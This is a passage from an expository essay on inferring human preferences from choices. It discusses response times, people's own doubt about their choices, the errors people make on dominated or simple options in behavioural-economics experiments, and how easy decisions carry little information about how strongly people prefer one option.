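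A learner can infer only the product of β and the rewards from choices alone, but decision times can separate the two. Suppose a cautious person has a threshold of 2 and values x only 0.5 more than y, while a hasty person has a threshold of 0.5 and values x 2 more. Both choose x 88 percent of the time, but the cautious person takes 3.05 units of time on average and the hasty one 0.19, which is 16 times faster. If the model is right, a learner that records decision times can tell a cautious person with a weak preference from a hasty person with a strong one.

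The model may not be right, so Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, ask what we can infer about preferences without a fixed theory of the noise. They find that we can infer nothing from choices alone. In their example, somebody chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a one-in-20 chance of paying 20. This person's appetite for risk varies, and they take the sure payment 60 percent of the time. An analyst who assumes that the noise is symmetric will conclude that they prefer the sure payment. But on average the ticket is worth 0.05 more to them, because it is worth at most 0.83 less than the sure payment when they turn it down and up to 2.31 more when they take it.

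Times can expose this pattern if people choose faster when they feel more strongly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, on this assumption, a person values x at least as much as y on average if

P(x) × F_x(t) ≥ P(y) × F_y(t) for every time t,

where F_x(t) is the share of the choices of x that the person makes within time t. In other words, x must be level or ahead at every deadline we might set. Say that somebody chooses x 60 times out of 100. If they choose x 20 times and y 10 times within the first second, and x stays ahead from then on, we can infer that they like x at least as much. If they choose x 10 times and y 15 times within the first second, the test gives no answer, because the choices of y are fewer but may reflect stronger feelings.

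We can use the test from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues without knowing how the noise is distributed or how much faster people choose when they feel strongly. They show that it still always finds the right preference when the data come from a drift-diffusion model, or from any model with symmetric noise in which stronger feelings produce faster choices.

The assumption about speed is harder to check. For a single pair of options, they prove that some model in which stronger feelings produce faster choices can fit any combination of choices and times, so no data on that pair could refute it. They also assume that people choose whichever option they value more at that moment. If someone's evidence instead drifted towards the option they value less, their choices and times would be exactly those of a person with the opposite values, so timing people does not rule out the possibility that their values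 are the reverse of what their choices suggest.

Response times help predict what people will choose. If someone quickly takes cake over bread but hesitates before taking fruit over bread, we can guess that they would take cake over fruit, even if we have never seen them choose between the two. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues worked out how to define "quickly" for this purpose, assuming symmetric noise, and correctly predicted 81 percent of new choices in a snack dataset. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, applied the method to two datasets of risky choices. It correctly predicted 76 and 72 percent of new choices, compared with at most 60 and 59 percent for the standard methods they tried. To predict how often people would choose each option, they also assumed that the noise had the same form for every pair, and the advantage disappeared.

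### Preference learners with a stopwatch

Decision times are most useful when a person almost always chooses the same option. With a threshold of 1, a person who values x more than y by 3 picks y about once in 400 choices. If the difference were 6, they would pick y about once in 160,000. A learner that sees only choices would need a great many of them to tell these two cases apart, but the average decision takes half as long in the second case.

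*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) presents an algorithm that uses this. It counts each choice of x as 1 and each choice of y as −1, then divides the average choice by the average time, which gives v / b. In simulations based on three datasets from human participants, the algorithm found a person's favourite option more reliably than one that used only choices. The researchers generated the simulated answers from a drift-diffusion model fitted to each participant, so the simulated people followed the model perfectly. Real people may not, and the researchers warn that crowd workers' attention can wander.

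*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes less about what response times mean. It compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's answers, and uses only their order, treating a faster answer as a stronger preference. In tests where the response times were also simulated, it needed only 61 to 83 percent of the data to match the accuracy of a standard method that learns from choices alone. When applied to language models, it measured the strength of a preference by how much annotators agreed, not by how fast they answered.

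Developers usually pool answers from many anonymous people, which creates another problem. Suppose three people compare two chatbot answers, x and y. One person values x more than y by 3 points, and the other two value y more than x by 1 point. On average x is better by a third of a point, but if all three people have a threshold of 1, they will choose x only 41 percent of the time. A learner that uses only their choices will favour y. If it also had their response times, it could detect that the choices of x tend to be faster.

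Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together are enough to recover the average preference, even if each anonymous person answers only once. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that when a system has to adapt to new kinds of user, choices alone are not always enough, but choices with response times can be.

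The gain on real data was modest. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They described the average preference as a direction, set by how much people cared about money relative to delay. With 5,000 choices, the standard method's estimate was off by 6 to 7 degrees and theirs by less than 4. They calculated the correct direction from each participant's own choices, so this tested how well the methods pooled people's preferences, not how well they detected mistakes.

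Their proof also assumes that everybody has the same threshold. If thresholds differ, someone who answers hastily will look like someone who cares a great deal, and the learner will give their wishes too much weight. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid comparing one person's speed with another's, but this requires knowing which answers came from the same person, or at least from similar people. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models do not yet include response times.

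### The chooser's own doubt

A researcher can also ask people, after each choice, how likely it is that they picked the best option. Economists use the term "cognitive uncertainty" for the probability people give that they chose wrong, so someone who is 80 percent sure has a cognitive uncertainty of 20 percent. The researcher doesn't need to know which option is best, because people judge their choices by their own standards.

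Shubatt and Yang use this measure, following earlier work by the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber. In all three of their domains, participants were less sure of their choices when the options involved more severe trade-offs. In the phone-plan experiment, where the right answers were known, errors and uncertainty rose together, so people had at least some idea of when they were likely to be wrong.

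Doubt also affects the values people put on things. Consider two lotteries:

- a 94 percent chance of $4.75
- a 19 percent chance of $23.50.

Both lotteries pay about $4.47 on average. In direct choices most people take the safer one, but they put a higher price on the long shot. Researchers usually find the price by having the person choose between the lottery and each sure sum on a list, and noting where the person switches. Shubatt and Yang suggest that people who have no idea where a lottery belongs on the list will, on average, switch in the middle. For the long shot, the list runs from zero to $23.50, so the middle is $11.75. For the safer lottery, the middle is about $2.38. Doubt therefore raises the price of the long shot and, if anything, lowers the price of the safer lottery.

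This is a form of behavioural attenuation, people's tendency to respond too weakly to facts because those facts are hard to process. If the chance of winning doubles, the price an unsure person puts on the bet rises, but by less than it should. A preference learner that treated these prices as accurate would infer that the person cared little about the odds.

Shubatt and Yang tested their explanation by changing the scale. They randomly assigned 151 participants either to price lotteries like these in money or to say what chance of winning $24 would be just as good. A long shot is easier to compare with a chance of winning $24 than with a sum of money. As Shubatt and Yang expected, participants' average doubt was 56 percent higher for long shots than for safe lotteries when they answered in money, but 16 percent lower when they answered in probabilities. Participants who answered in probabilities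 also valued the safe lotteries more highly than the long shots, in agreement with their direct choices.

A parallel experiment with 152 participants and delayed payments gave similar results. Among participants who answered in money, those with above-median doubt contradicted their own direct choices about 16 percentage points more often in each experiment. That difference is uncertain because there were so few participants, and for lotteries it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

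In a further experiment, 302 people valued both lotteries and delayed payments. Those who priced lotteries in money were risk-seeking when the chance of winning was small and risk-averse when it was large. Those who answered in probabilities showed the opposite pattern. A learner that treated both sets of answers as accurate would infer opposite attitudes to risk just because the question was worded differently. People were least sure of their answers when the chance of winning was in the middle of the range, where comparisons were hardest, and most sure when it was close to zero or to certainty. A learner that asks people for scores or prices could use how unsure they are to decide which answers need correcting.

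We can rely on this measure only if people know when they are likely to be wrong. They may know this on average without knowing it in a particular case. People can also be sincere but wrong about their own thinking, as Thagard and Nisbett's examples showed.

### When the measures disagree

Measures of difficulty agree on average. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, people choosing between options with sharper trade-offs took longer, felt less sure and contradicted themselves more. But a preference learner has to decide whether to trust individual choices, and the measures can disagree about how hard an individual choice was.

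A fast choice may simply be careless. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. Researchers had found that people who decided quickly gave more, and some concluded that generosity comes naturally. In *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018) used some games where the equilibrium contribution, the amount a self-interested player would give, was below the middle of the permitted range and others where it was above. Fast players gave more than slow ones in the first kind of game and less in the second. They also responded less to incentives and made more mistakes.

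Random slips would produce this pattern. If players can give anything from 0 to 20, careless contributions will average about 10, which looks generous when the equilibrium is 5 and stingy when it is 15. A learner that treated speed as a sign of strong feeling would give these choices the most weight. The drift-diffusion model can describe such players by giving them a low threshold, but then the learner has to estimate each person's threshold before it can interpret their speed.

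Habit causes a different disagreement between the measures. A shopper who buys the same coffee every week takes about a second and has no doubts, although the shelf is full of brands that differ in price, taste and strength. This decision is hard by the measure of trade-offs but easy by the other two. The shopper may have compared the brands carefully years ago, or picked one at random and never thought about it again. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses and competing ways of deciding complicate the link between speed and preference.

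Asking people how sure they are sometimes tells us whether a quick decision was easy. Someone asked whether a distant digit of pi is even may answer immediately, because there is no point in thinking about it. Their speed suggests an easy decision, but they will say they are only 50 percent sure.

Slow choices are just as ambiguous. An annotator may take a long time because the two answers are long, because something interrupted them, or because the answers are almost equally good. If the answers are almost equally good, a mistake matters very little, but a mistake in a slow choice between two pension funds could cost a great deal. Neither the time taken nor the person's doubt shows whether a choice is difficult and important or just close. Shubatt and Yang could tell the difference in their phone-plan experiment because they had set the value of each plan themselves.

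All three measures can rate a decision as easy when the person is confidently mistaken about the options. The walker who set out for the closed café believed that it sold the same coffee as the others and was nearer. Given that belief, the other cafés were dominated options, and the walker chose quickly and without doubt. The measures can't detect the mistake because they only capture how hard it is to compare the options as the person sees them. A learner that combined them with the easy-decision rule would record a preference for a closed café over an open one, unless it also checked the opening hours.

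## Where people err on simple choices

The easy-decision rule assumes that people get easy decisions right. To test this, experimenters need questions with a known right answer, such as whether to take more money or less. They can also repeat a question and see whether people change their answers.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, did both with 80 students in Los Angeles. Each question offered two lotteries, and each lottery paid one of four equally likely amounts, in tokens worth five cents. In one part of the session, seven questions came up three times in a row, and the students knew that they would. Here is one question of each kind, with the share of students who changed their answer at least once on questions of that kind:

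| Kind | One lottery pays | The other pays | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated | 98, whatever happens | 103, whatever happens | 0% |
| Easy | 23, 23, 30 or 30 | 5, 5, 5 or 31 | 6% |
| Hard | 10, 10, 90 or 90 | 32, 45, 45 or 56 | 70% |

This part had four hard questions and two easy ones, so students had more chances to switch on the hard ones. But on each hard question alone, between 33 and 48 percent of students switched. On the dominated question, every student took the 103 tokens every time.

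The size of the difference between the options does not explain this. In another part of the session, where the repetitions were spread out, one question with a dominated option offered either 17 tokens for certain or an even chance of 17 or 18. The better option is worth half a token more on average, or about two and a half cents, but only 6 percent of students ever changed their answer. In one of the hard questions, the averages were 7.25 tokens apart, and 39 percent changed theirs. Under noisy rationality with a single β, we would expect more reversals where the difference is smaller. Students who dislike risk may care about more than averages, but Agranov and Ortoleva estimated each student's attitude to risk and still could not account for the gap.

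Many of the reversals may not have been errors. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked the students why they had switched, 79 percent of those who had switched said they did so on purpose, mostly to hedge between a safer lottery and a riskier one. Some students gave up a token to let a coin decide. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney later designed an experiment to separate the possible reasons for mixing options, and attributed most of the mixing to randomness in people's choices and only a little to a real taste for mixtures. Either way, a learner that took a student's latest answer to a hard question as a firm preference would often have to revise its conclusion a few seconds later.

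These results support the easy-decision rule, with one reservation. Agranov and Ortoleva used a pilot experiment to choose easy questions, which were ones that most people answered quickly and in the same way. But people who all misunderstand a question in the same way will also answer it quickly and alike, so only the dominated questions show that the students were right as well as consistent.

### Slips and misunderstandings

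Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee but presses the wrong button on the machine one time in ten. If the slips are independent, the probability that coffee wins a majority of 11 choices is about 3 in 10,000, and it shrinks with more choices. Slips don't reverse the preference, but they make it look weaker than it is, because a learner that assumes noisy rationality will explain them by a smaller difference in value.

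Now suppose that the labels on the machine are confusing, and 70 percent of the people who want tea press the button for coffee. With one customer, the learner has weak evidence of a preference for coffee. With a thousand customers, it has overwhelming evidence, and it is wrong. Noisy rationality will put the value of coffee above that of tea by

β × d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85,

and additional customers will only make this estimate more precise. What matters for a preference learner is therefore how many people err on simple choices, and also whether they err in the same direction.

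### Playing the wrong game

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, measured a preference they already knew. They gave each participant a card redeemable for $2 and, before revealing a randomly chosen buying price, asked for the lowest price at which the participant would sell it. If the buying price was at least as high as the participant's price, the card sold at the buying price. Otherwise the participant redeemed it for $2.

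The best answer is $2. Someone who asks for $3 would miss a sale at $2.50 and get only $2, and asking for more never raises the price they receive. But only about one in six of the 245 participants came within five cents of $2 on their first attempt.

Many of them seem to have thought that they would receive whatever price they named. If the buying price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $6 (an illustrative range), a person with this belief who asks for s expects to earn

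2 + (s − 2) × (6 − s) / 6,

which is highest when s is 4. This person has solved the problem correctly, but it is the wrong problem. A learner that trusted the answer would infer that a card worth exactly $2 was worth $4 to them. The mistake is also cheap. Under the real rules, asking for $4 instead of $2 costs this person 33 cents on average, so neither their earnings nor a few rounds of practice would give them much reason to notice it.

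Cason and Plott conclude that we should not automatically treat choices as revealing preferences, because a mistake about the rules can look like an unusual taste. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the poor answers. Their further tests suggest that confusion about who sets the price doesn't fully explain these answers, and that people also misread the procedure in other ways. This makes the answers harder to correct, since a learner would have to know how each person misunderstood the procedure.

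Confusion does not explain every odd answer. People often demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which is called the endowment effect. Cason and Plott had suggested that misreading the procedure might explain this too. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) tested the idea with a version of the task that showed who understood it, and reports a robust effect even among participants who could calculate their payoffs correctly. Their understanding of the rules does not show whether they really value things more when they own them or are making some other mistake.

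### Thinking through what might happen

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the object is worth to you is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the other bidders do. Suppose the object is worth $10 to you and you bid $11. The extra dollar changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $10 and $11, and then you pay more than the object is worth to you. Bidders in laboratories still tend to bid too much, so a learner that treated their bids as their values would overestimate how much they valued the object.

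Far fewer people make this mistake when the price rises on a clock and they only have to decide when to drop out. Li (2017) explains the difference with a stricter condition in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the first point where it departs from an alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best.

When the clock is at $7, a bidder who values the object at $10 can't do worse by staying in until $10 than by quitting now. Once the clock passes $10, the bidder can't gain by staying. Sealed bids fail the condition because the best result of overbidding is better than the worst result of bidding honestly. A bid of $11 might win the object for $6, while a bid of $10 might win nothing. To see that honesty is still best, the bidder has to consider the possible rival bids one at a time and notice that whenever $11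 would win the object for $6, $10 would too.

Li compared three pairs of procedures in the laboratory. Both procedures in each pair had a dominant strategy that led to the same outcome, but the strategy was obviously dominant in only one. Participants played it significantly more often when it was obvious, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

Staying in until the price reaches your value is obviously dominant whatever your value is. A preference learner that knows only the rules can therefore tell that the decision is easy without first knowing what the bidder wants, which avoids much of the circularity in the easy-decision rule.

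Li's definition may not identify what helps people, however. Students in Berlin bid in several versions of these auctions, including one in which they submitted sealed bids and then only watched a clock reveal the result. Watching the clock accounted for about half of the improvement after the first few rounds, although it doesn't make honest bidding any more obvious in Li's sense. Letting the students bid live, which does make it obvious, added only 12 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the rest came from seeing how many rivals were still bidding. The formats that satisfy Li's definition did reduce errors in the first rounds, when the students had no experience.

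Uncertainty can also make a problem harder when the arithmetic stays the same. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) studied this with a task about buying a company. Suppose the company is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that covers it. An offer of 120 always succeeds, but it loses 90 when the company is worth 30 to the buyer and gains 60 when it is worth 180, for an average loss of 15. An offer of 20 succeeds only when the company is worth 20 to its owner, so it gains 10 half the time, for an average gain of 5.

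In the version without uncertainty, there are two companies, one of each kind, and the buyer makes the same offer to both. The calculation is the same, except that it gives totals instead of averages. Participants made the better offer more often in this version. A learner that watched people make high offers for the uncertain company might infer that they enjoyed gambling or wanted a company at almost any price. The same people would have looked more careful if the experimenters had given them the version with two companies.

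### Dominated options that people choose

Dominance did not protect the participants in a series of experiments that the psychologist Michael Birnbaum began in the 1990s. He asked students to choose between two lotteries:

- A: a 90 percent chance of $96, a 5 percent chance of $14 and a 5 percent chance of $12
- B: an 85 percent chance of $96, a 5 percent chance of $90 and a 10 percent chance of $12.

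About 70 percent chose B. But A is better, as we can see by imagining 100 tickets for each lottery and lining them up:

| Tickets | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | $96 | $96 |
| 5 | $96 | $90 |
| 5 | $14 | $12 |
| 5 | $12 | $12 |

When Birnbaum described the lotteries in this split form, with the same prizes and chances, only around one student in ten chose B. In the original form, A seems to have one good prize and two bad ones, while B has two good prizes and one bad one, and many people may be responding to that.

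Choosing B violates what economists call stochastic dominance, because A offers at least as good a chance as B of reaching any sum of money. No attitude to risk can justify that choice in someone who prefers more money to less. Yet a learner that collected thousands of answers to the original question would infer with certainty that people preferred B. If it followed the strict easy-decision rule and counted every choice involving a dominated option as easy, it would record this as a fact about their wishes. But Birnbaum's two versions show that some dominated options are much easier to spot than others.

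The same failure can cost people a lot of money outside the laboratory. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) examined the health plans chosen by 23,894 employees of a large American firm. Employees built their own plans from 48 combinations that differed only in price and in how they divided medical costs between the employee and the insurer. One element was the deductible, the amount an employee pays for treatment each year before the insurer starts to contribute. Because of how the firm set prices, nearly every plan with a lower deductible was worse than an otherwise identical plan with a higher one.

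Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 adds $600 to the yearly premium. A healthy employee pays $600 more for nothing. An employee with large medical bills saves $500 on them but still ends the year $100 worse off. The lower deductible therefore loses money for every employee, however ill they expect to be.

Most of the employees chose a dominated plan. The excess cost equaled 24 percent of their chosen plans' premiums, and low earners were especially likely to make the mistake. Most employees did not switch to a better plan the following year.

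No degree of risk aversion can explain these choices, although that is how an insurance economist would normally explain a preference for low deductibles. A learner that assumed people chose well would have to infer that they want to avoid deductibles for their own sake. They might, perhaps because they find unexpected bills upsetting or hard to pay at short notice. Bhargava and colleagues tested this and other explanations in experiments with hypothetical plans. Participants made similar choices from much shorter menus, so the number of plans was not the main problem. Most of them also did not seem to have an informed preference for low deductibles. They understood health insurance poorly and did not compare what a lower deductible cost with what it could save.

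The subtraction is easy. An employee who saw a table of total costs for a healthy year and a bad year could probably find the better plan in a few seconds. But for someone who doesn't know to make this comparison, the decision isn't easy in the sense that a preference learner needs, even if they choose quickly and feel sure.

### Risky choices without the risk

Some of the best-known findings about people's tastes may come from such mistakes. People tend to value a small chance of winning at more than its average payoff, and a large chance at less. The pattern reverses for losses. Psychologists call these four tendencies the fourfold pattern. Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, explains them by supposing that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

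In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) looked for the pattern in choices without risk. He recruited 184 people online and showed them sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and ten were empty. Under the lottery rule, a participant who acquired the set received the contents of one randomly chosen box. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they received the total divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is an error.

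Participants valued mirrors and lotteries nearly the same way. They undervalued the mirror with 90 full boxes and overvalued the one with ten. The fourfold pattern was about 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong. Participants who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from average values with lotteries (correlation 0.68). Only 14 percent of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, whereas we would expect everyone to do so if a taste for or against risk were the cause.

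Oprea also used four boxes instead of 100 to make the arithmetic easier, but this changed little. He concludes that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem properly and fall back on rough shortcuts. He cites Martínez-Marquina and colleagues as a reason to think real lotteries may be even harder. If he is right, a learner that infers people's attitude to risk from the prices they put on lotteries will mostly be measuring their shortcuts.

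The psychologist Uri Simonsohn published a critique of Oprea's experiment on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, based on a reanalysis with Banki, Walatka and Wu. Before the main task, participants had answered simple multiple-choice questions about the two rules, and 75 percent got at least one wrong. Among the remaining quarter, the median answer for mirrors was usually correct, but lottery prices still fitted prospect theory. The reanalysis also found that about 21 percent of Oprea's participants had valued a clearly worse set above a better one, such as ten full boxes over 90, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments.

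Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and their error rate on the questions about the mirror rule fell by more than half as they went. Only 10 percent consistently confused mirrors with lotteries. He also points out that even among participants with no wrong answers, the average valuation of mirrors followed the fourfold pattern, and about three quarters of all errors were in that direction.

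Means and medians can disagree in this way if some people answer carelessly. Suppose that four fifths of participants correctly value ten full boxes at $2.50, and the rest pick a random number between 0 and $25, averaging $12.50. The median will be close to $2.50, but the mean will be

0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50.

With 90 full boxes, the same mixture gives a mean of $20.50 instead of $22.50. Careless answers alone can produce the pattern, much as doubt does in Shubatt and Yang's account of lottery prices. They also err mostly in one direction, because nine tenths of the numbers between $0 and $25 are above $2.50. So the direction of the errors, which Oprea emphasises, doesn't show whether people used a systematic shortcut or answered at random. Wu (2025) adds in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* that such noise can also produce the correlation between mirrors and lotteries, since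 a careless person is careless about both.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. Oprea counts low effort as a response to complexity, while his critics call it measurement error from a confusing experiment. Either way, a preference learner should distrust the prices. The critics have the better argument about earlier research, because participants in those experiments were much less confused, and Oprea's data can't show that those participants' attitudes to risk were mistakes too. Direct choices between two options would help, since careless answers would push the results towards an even split rather than the fourfold pattern. The evidence from such choices conflicts so far. Oprea cites an experiment by Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically, while Simonsohn describes one by Wu in which they treated the two very differently.

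Random errors average out when people choose between two options many times, but not when they name a price or give a score on a fixed scale.

### When other options change the answer

Even when every comparison looks simple, a person's choice can depend on what else is on offer. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) discusses an experiment with two gambles, an 83 percent chance of $12 and a 67 percent chance of $15. Both are worth about $10 on average, so it is hard to choose between them. The experimenter added a third gamble, a decoy that was plainly worse than one of the two. It was either a 78 percent chance of $10, which has a lower probability and a lower payout than the first gamble, or a 62 percent chance of $13, which is worse than the second in the same way.

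Adding a decoy attracts people to whichever gamble dominates it, though it should make no difference because hardly anyone should want the decoy itself. In about 20 percent of the pairs of problems, participants chose the safer gamble with one decoy and the riskier gamble with the other. In an experiment with consumer goods such as cars, restaurants and beers, 93 participants chose between two products, then chose again two weeks later with a decoy added. The share of the product that dominated the decoy rose by nine percentage points. A learner that saw only one version of these menus would infer a preference that the menu had helped to create.

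Howes and colleagues argue that people whose choice between A and B changes when a decoy, D, is added may be making the best of unreliable mental arithmetic, though they are usually considered irrational. It's hard to work out what a gamble is worth, but easy to see which of two prizes is larger. Suppose someone knows only that B is better than D. B can't be the worst of the three, and if all the remaining orders are equally likely, B is the best with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. Howes and colleagues show that a chooser with noisy estimates earns more on average by using such comparisons than by ignoring them. On this account, the decoy changes people's evidence about the options without changing their preferences.

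The easy-decision rule still holds with decoys if the learner applies it to the decision as a whole. Rejecting the decoy is easy, but choosing between the other two gambles is as hard as before. The decoy makes that hard choice feel easy by providing an obvious reason to pick one of them. A learner that judged easiness by signs such as a dominated option would therefore treat these choices as reliable just when the menu was influencing them most. If a person chooses the first gamble over the 78 percent decoy, the learner can safely infer only that the person prefers the first gamble to the decoy.

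A chain of simple choices can also lead somewhere the person doesn't want to go. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky studied choices among five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 |

Tversky offered people five gambles, ranging from a, with the largest prize, to e, with the best chance of winning. He showed the chances as slices of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and people tended to choose the larger prize. They chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the difference in chances between a and e was easy to see, and many chose e over a. Six of his eight participants showed cycles like this, though he had picked the eight from a larger group because they seemed prone to them. Regenwetter and colleagues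 later argued that most of the data psychologists had taken for cycles could come from people whose preferences are consistent at any given moment but change from one moment to the next.

Even an occasional cycle makes the order of questions matter. Suppose an assistant asks someone with these preferences to compare e with d, then the winner with c, and so on up the table. The person ends up with a, even though they would choose e over a in a direct comparison. Each step took little thought but ignored a small difference in the chance of winning, and these differences added up. On average, a pays $1.46, compared with $1.83 for e.

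### Stakes, and the easiness that remains

Participants may make errors in the laboratory because they have little to lose. Agranov and Ortoleva repeated one of their hard questions with stakes ten times higher, so that some of the 26 Caltech students could win $45 in 15 minutes. Half of them still switched, compared with 45 percent in the original experiment, so switching on hard questions isn't just boredom. But the students may have been hedging, and people have no reason to stop hedging when more is at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether higher stakes reduce errors.

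Oprea's experiment is more direct evidence about errors. When he ran it with 113 university students and five times the incentives, the fourfold pattern weakened in both lotteries and mirrors but didn't disappear. The pattern was 82 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 54 percent as strong. We can't tell how much of the weakening came from the higher incentives, because the students also had more training and probably knew more mathematics than the online participants.

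Higher stakes give people a reason to check their work. That should reduce slips, but it may not help somebody who has misread the rules, since a wrong answer can look correct under the rules as they understand them. The employees with dominated health plans had hundreds of dollars at stake and could change their minds a year later. Agranov and Ortoleva mention another high-stakes case, in which applicants to German universities had to submit several rankings at once, only one of which would count. Many submitted contradictory rankings for no strategic reason. Choosing a university is hard, though, so these contradictions are not evidence against the easy-decision rule.

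Errors are easier to identify in a laboratory because experimenters can decide what things are worth. If they will redeem a card for $2, a participant who prices it at $4 has made a mistake, whatever their tastes. We rarely know what things are worth outside the laboratory, which is why the firm's pricing of its health plans was so useful. But laboratory error rates don't tell us how often people make the same errors in daily life. Participants face unfamiliar rules, alone and in a single sitting, while an employee can ask a colleague which plan to take. But participants often learn the right answer afterwards, while an employee never sees what the year would have cost under another plan. Experimenters also can't offer people the choice about shooting their own foot, so we rely on common sense for this clearest example of an easy decision.

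A large difference in value between the options does little by itself to protect the rule from people's mistakes. The employees lost a quarter of their premiums. People also make mistakes when the right answer takes little computation, because they first have to know which computation to do, and many participants with cards, boxes and health plans did not. They can choose wrongly even when all their criteria favor the same option, if the description hides this, as in Birnbaum's first question. People do seem to choose correctly nearly every time when they understand the rules and can compare the options feature by feature, with one at least as good on every feature. The choice between 98 and 103 tokens is like this, and so is Birnbaum's question once the tickets are lined up.

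A learner could look for this kind of easiness by asking the same question in more than one form. If a person prefers B when the lottery is shown with three prizes and A when it is shown with four rows of tickets, at least one answer depends on the presentation, but the disagreement doesn't show which. We trust the second answer partly because we assume that people would rather have $96 than $90. Also, someone who has seen the tickets lined up will probably call their first answer a mistake, and hardly anyone who chose A from the table would want to go back to B.

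## Why easy decisions carry less information

Nearly everybody would refuse to shoot themselves in the foot. That choice shows that they want to keep the foot, but not how much they would pay to keep it, or how much risk of injuring it they would accept for a shorter drive to work. An assistant that plans the drive has to weigh saving a few minutes against a tiny chance of injury, so it needs information about how strongly the person wants to save time and to avoid injury.

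The noisy-rationality formula lets us measure what is missing. Suppose β is 1 and one option is worth d more than the other. The person then chooses the better option with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Statisticians measure how much one choice tells us about d by its Fisher information, which here is

information = p × (1 − p).

A choice carries the most information about d when both options are equally likely to be chosen, and close to zero when the outcome is almost certain. After n choices, the typical error in an estimate of d is roughly 1 / √(n × information per choice).

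| Gap in value (d) | Better option chosen | Information per choice | Choices needed for a typical error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | about 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.235 | about 110 |

If people choose according to the formula, we learn about thirteen times as much about the size of the gap from the close call as from the easy decision, but much less about which option is better. One choice between the options that are 4 apart favors the better one 98 percent of the time, while a majority of 11 choices between the options that are 0.5 apart does so only 80 percent of the time. The easy-decision rule infers only which option is better, so it loses little by ignoring close calls if that is all we need.

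*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* gives the example of an online retailer whose customers skip nearly everything it recommends. The retailer can't easily tell which products they mildly dislike and which they would never buy.

### What a few slips do to the estimate

Now suppose that people choose at random 5 percent of the time, perhaps because they are distracted, and follow the formula otherwise. They choose the better of the two options that are 4 apart with probability

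0.95 × 0.982 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.958.

A learner that doesn't know about the slips will infer a gap of ln(0.958 / 0.042), or 3.1, instead of 4. For the options 0.5 apart, it will infer 0.47. The slips reduce the first estimate by 22 percent and the second by only 5 percent.

The distortion gets worse as preferences get stronger. These people choose the worse option at least 2.5 percent of the time, no matter how much better the other one is, so the learner can never infer a gap above ln(0.975 / 0.025), or 3.66. It would estimate a true gap of 8 as 3.65. If someone cared twice as much about keeping a foot as about keeping a car, with gaps of 8 and 4, the learner would infer that they cared only 17 percent more about the foot.

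Easy choices are therefore good evidence of which option people prefer but poor evidence of how strongly they prefer it. A learner that accepts only easy choices has poor evidence for the strengths it estimates with the formula.

### The most informative difference

The factor of thirteen applies to the gap between two particular options. A learner usually wants to know something more general, such as how much a person cares about each centimetre between their laptop and the coffee that a robot is carrying past it. Suppose each extra centimetre is worth 0.5 to them, and the robot shows them videos of two paths that are otherwise alike. The information about the value of a centimetre is the difference in centimetres, squared, times p × (1 − p):

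| Difference between the paths | Gap in value | Better path chosen | Information about the value of 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 5 cm | 2.5 | 92% | 1.75 |
| 8 cm | 4 | 98% | 1.13 |
| 20 cm | 10 | over 99.99% | 0.02 |

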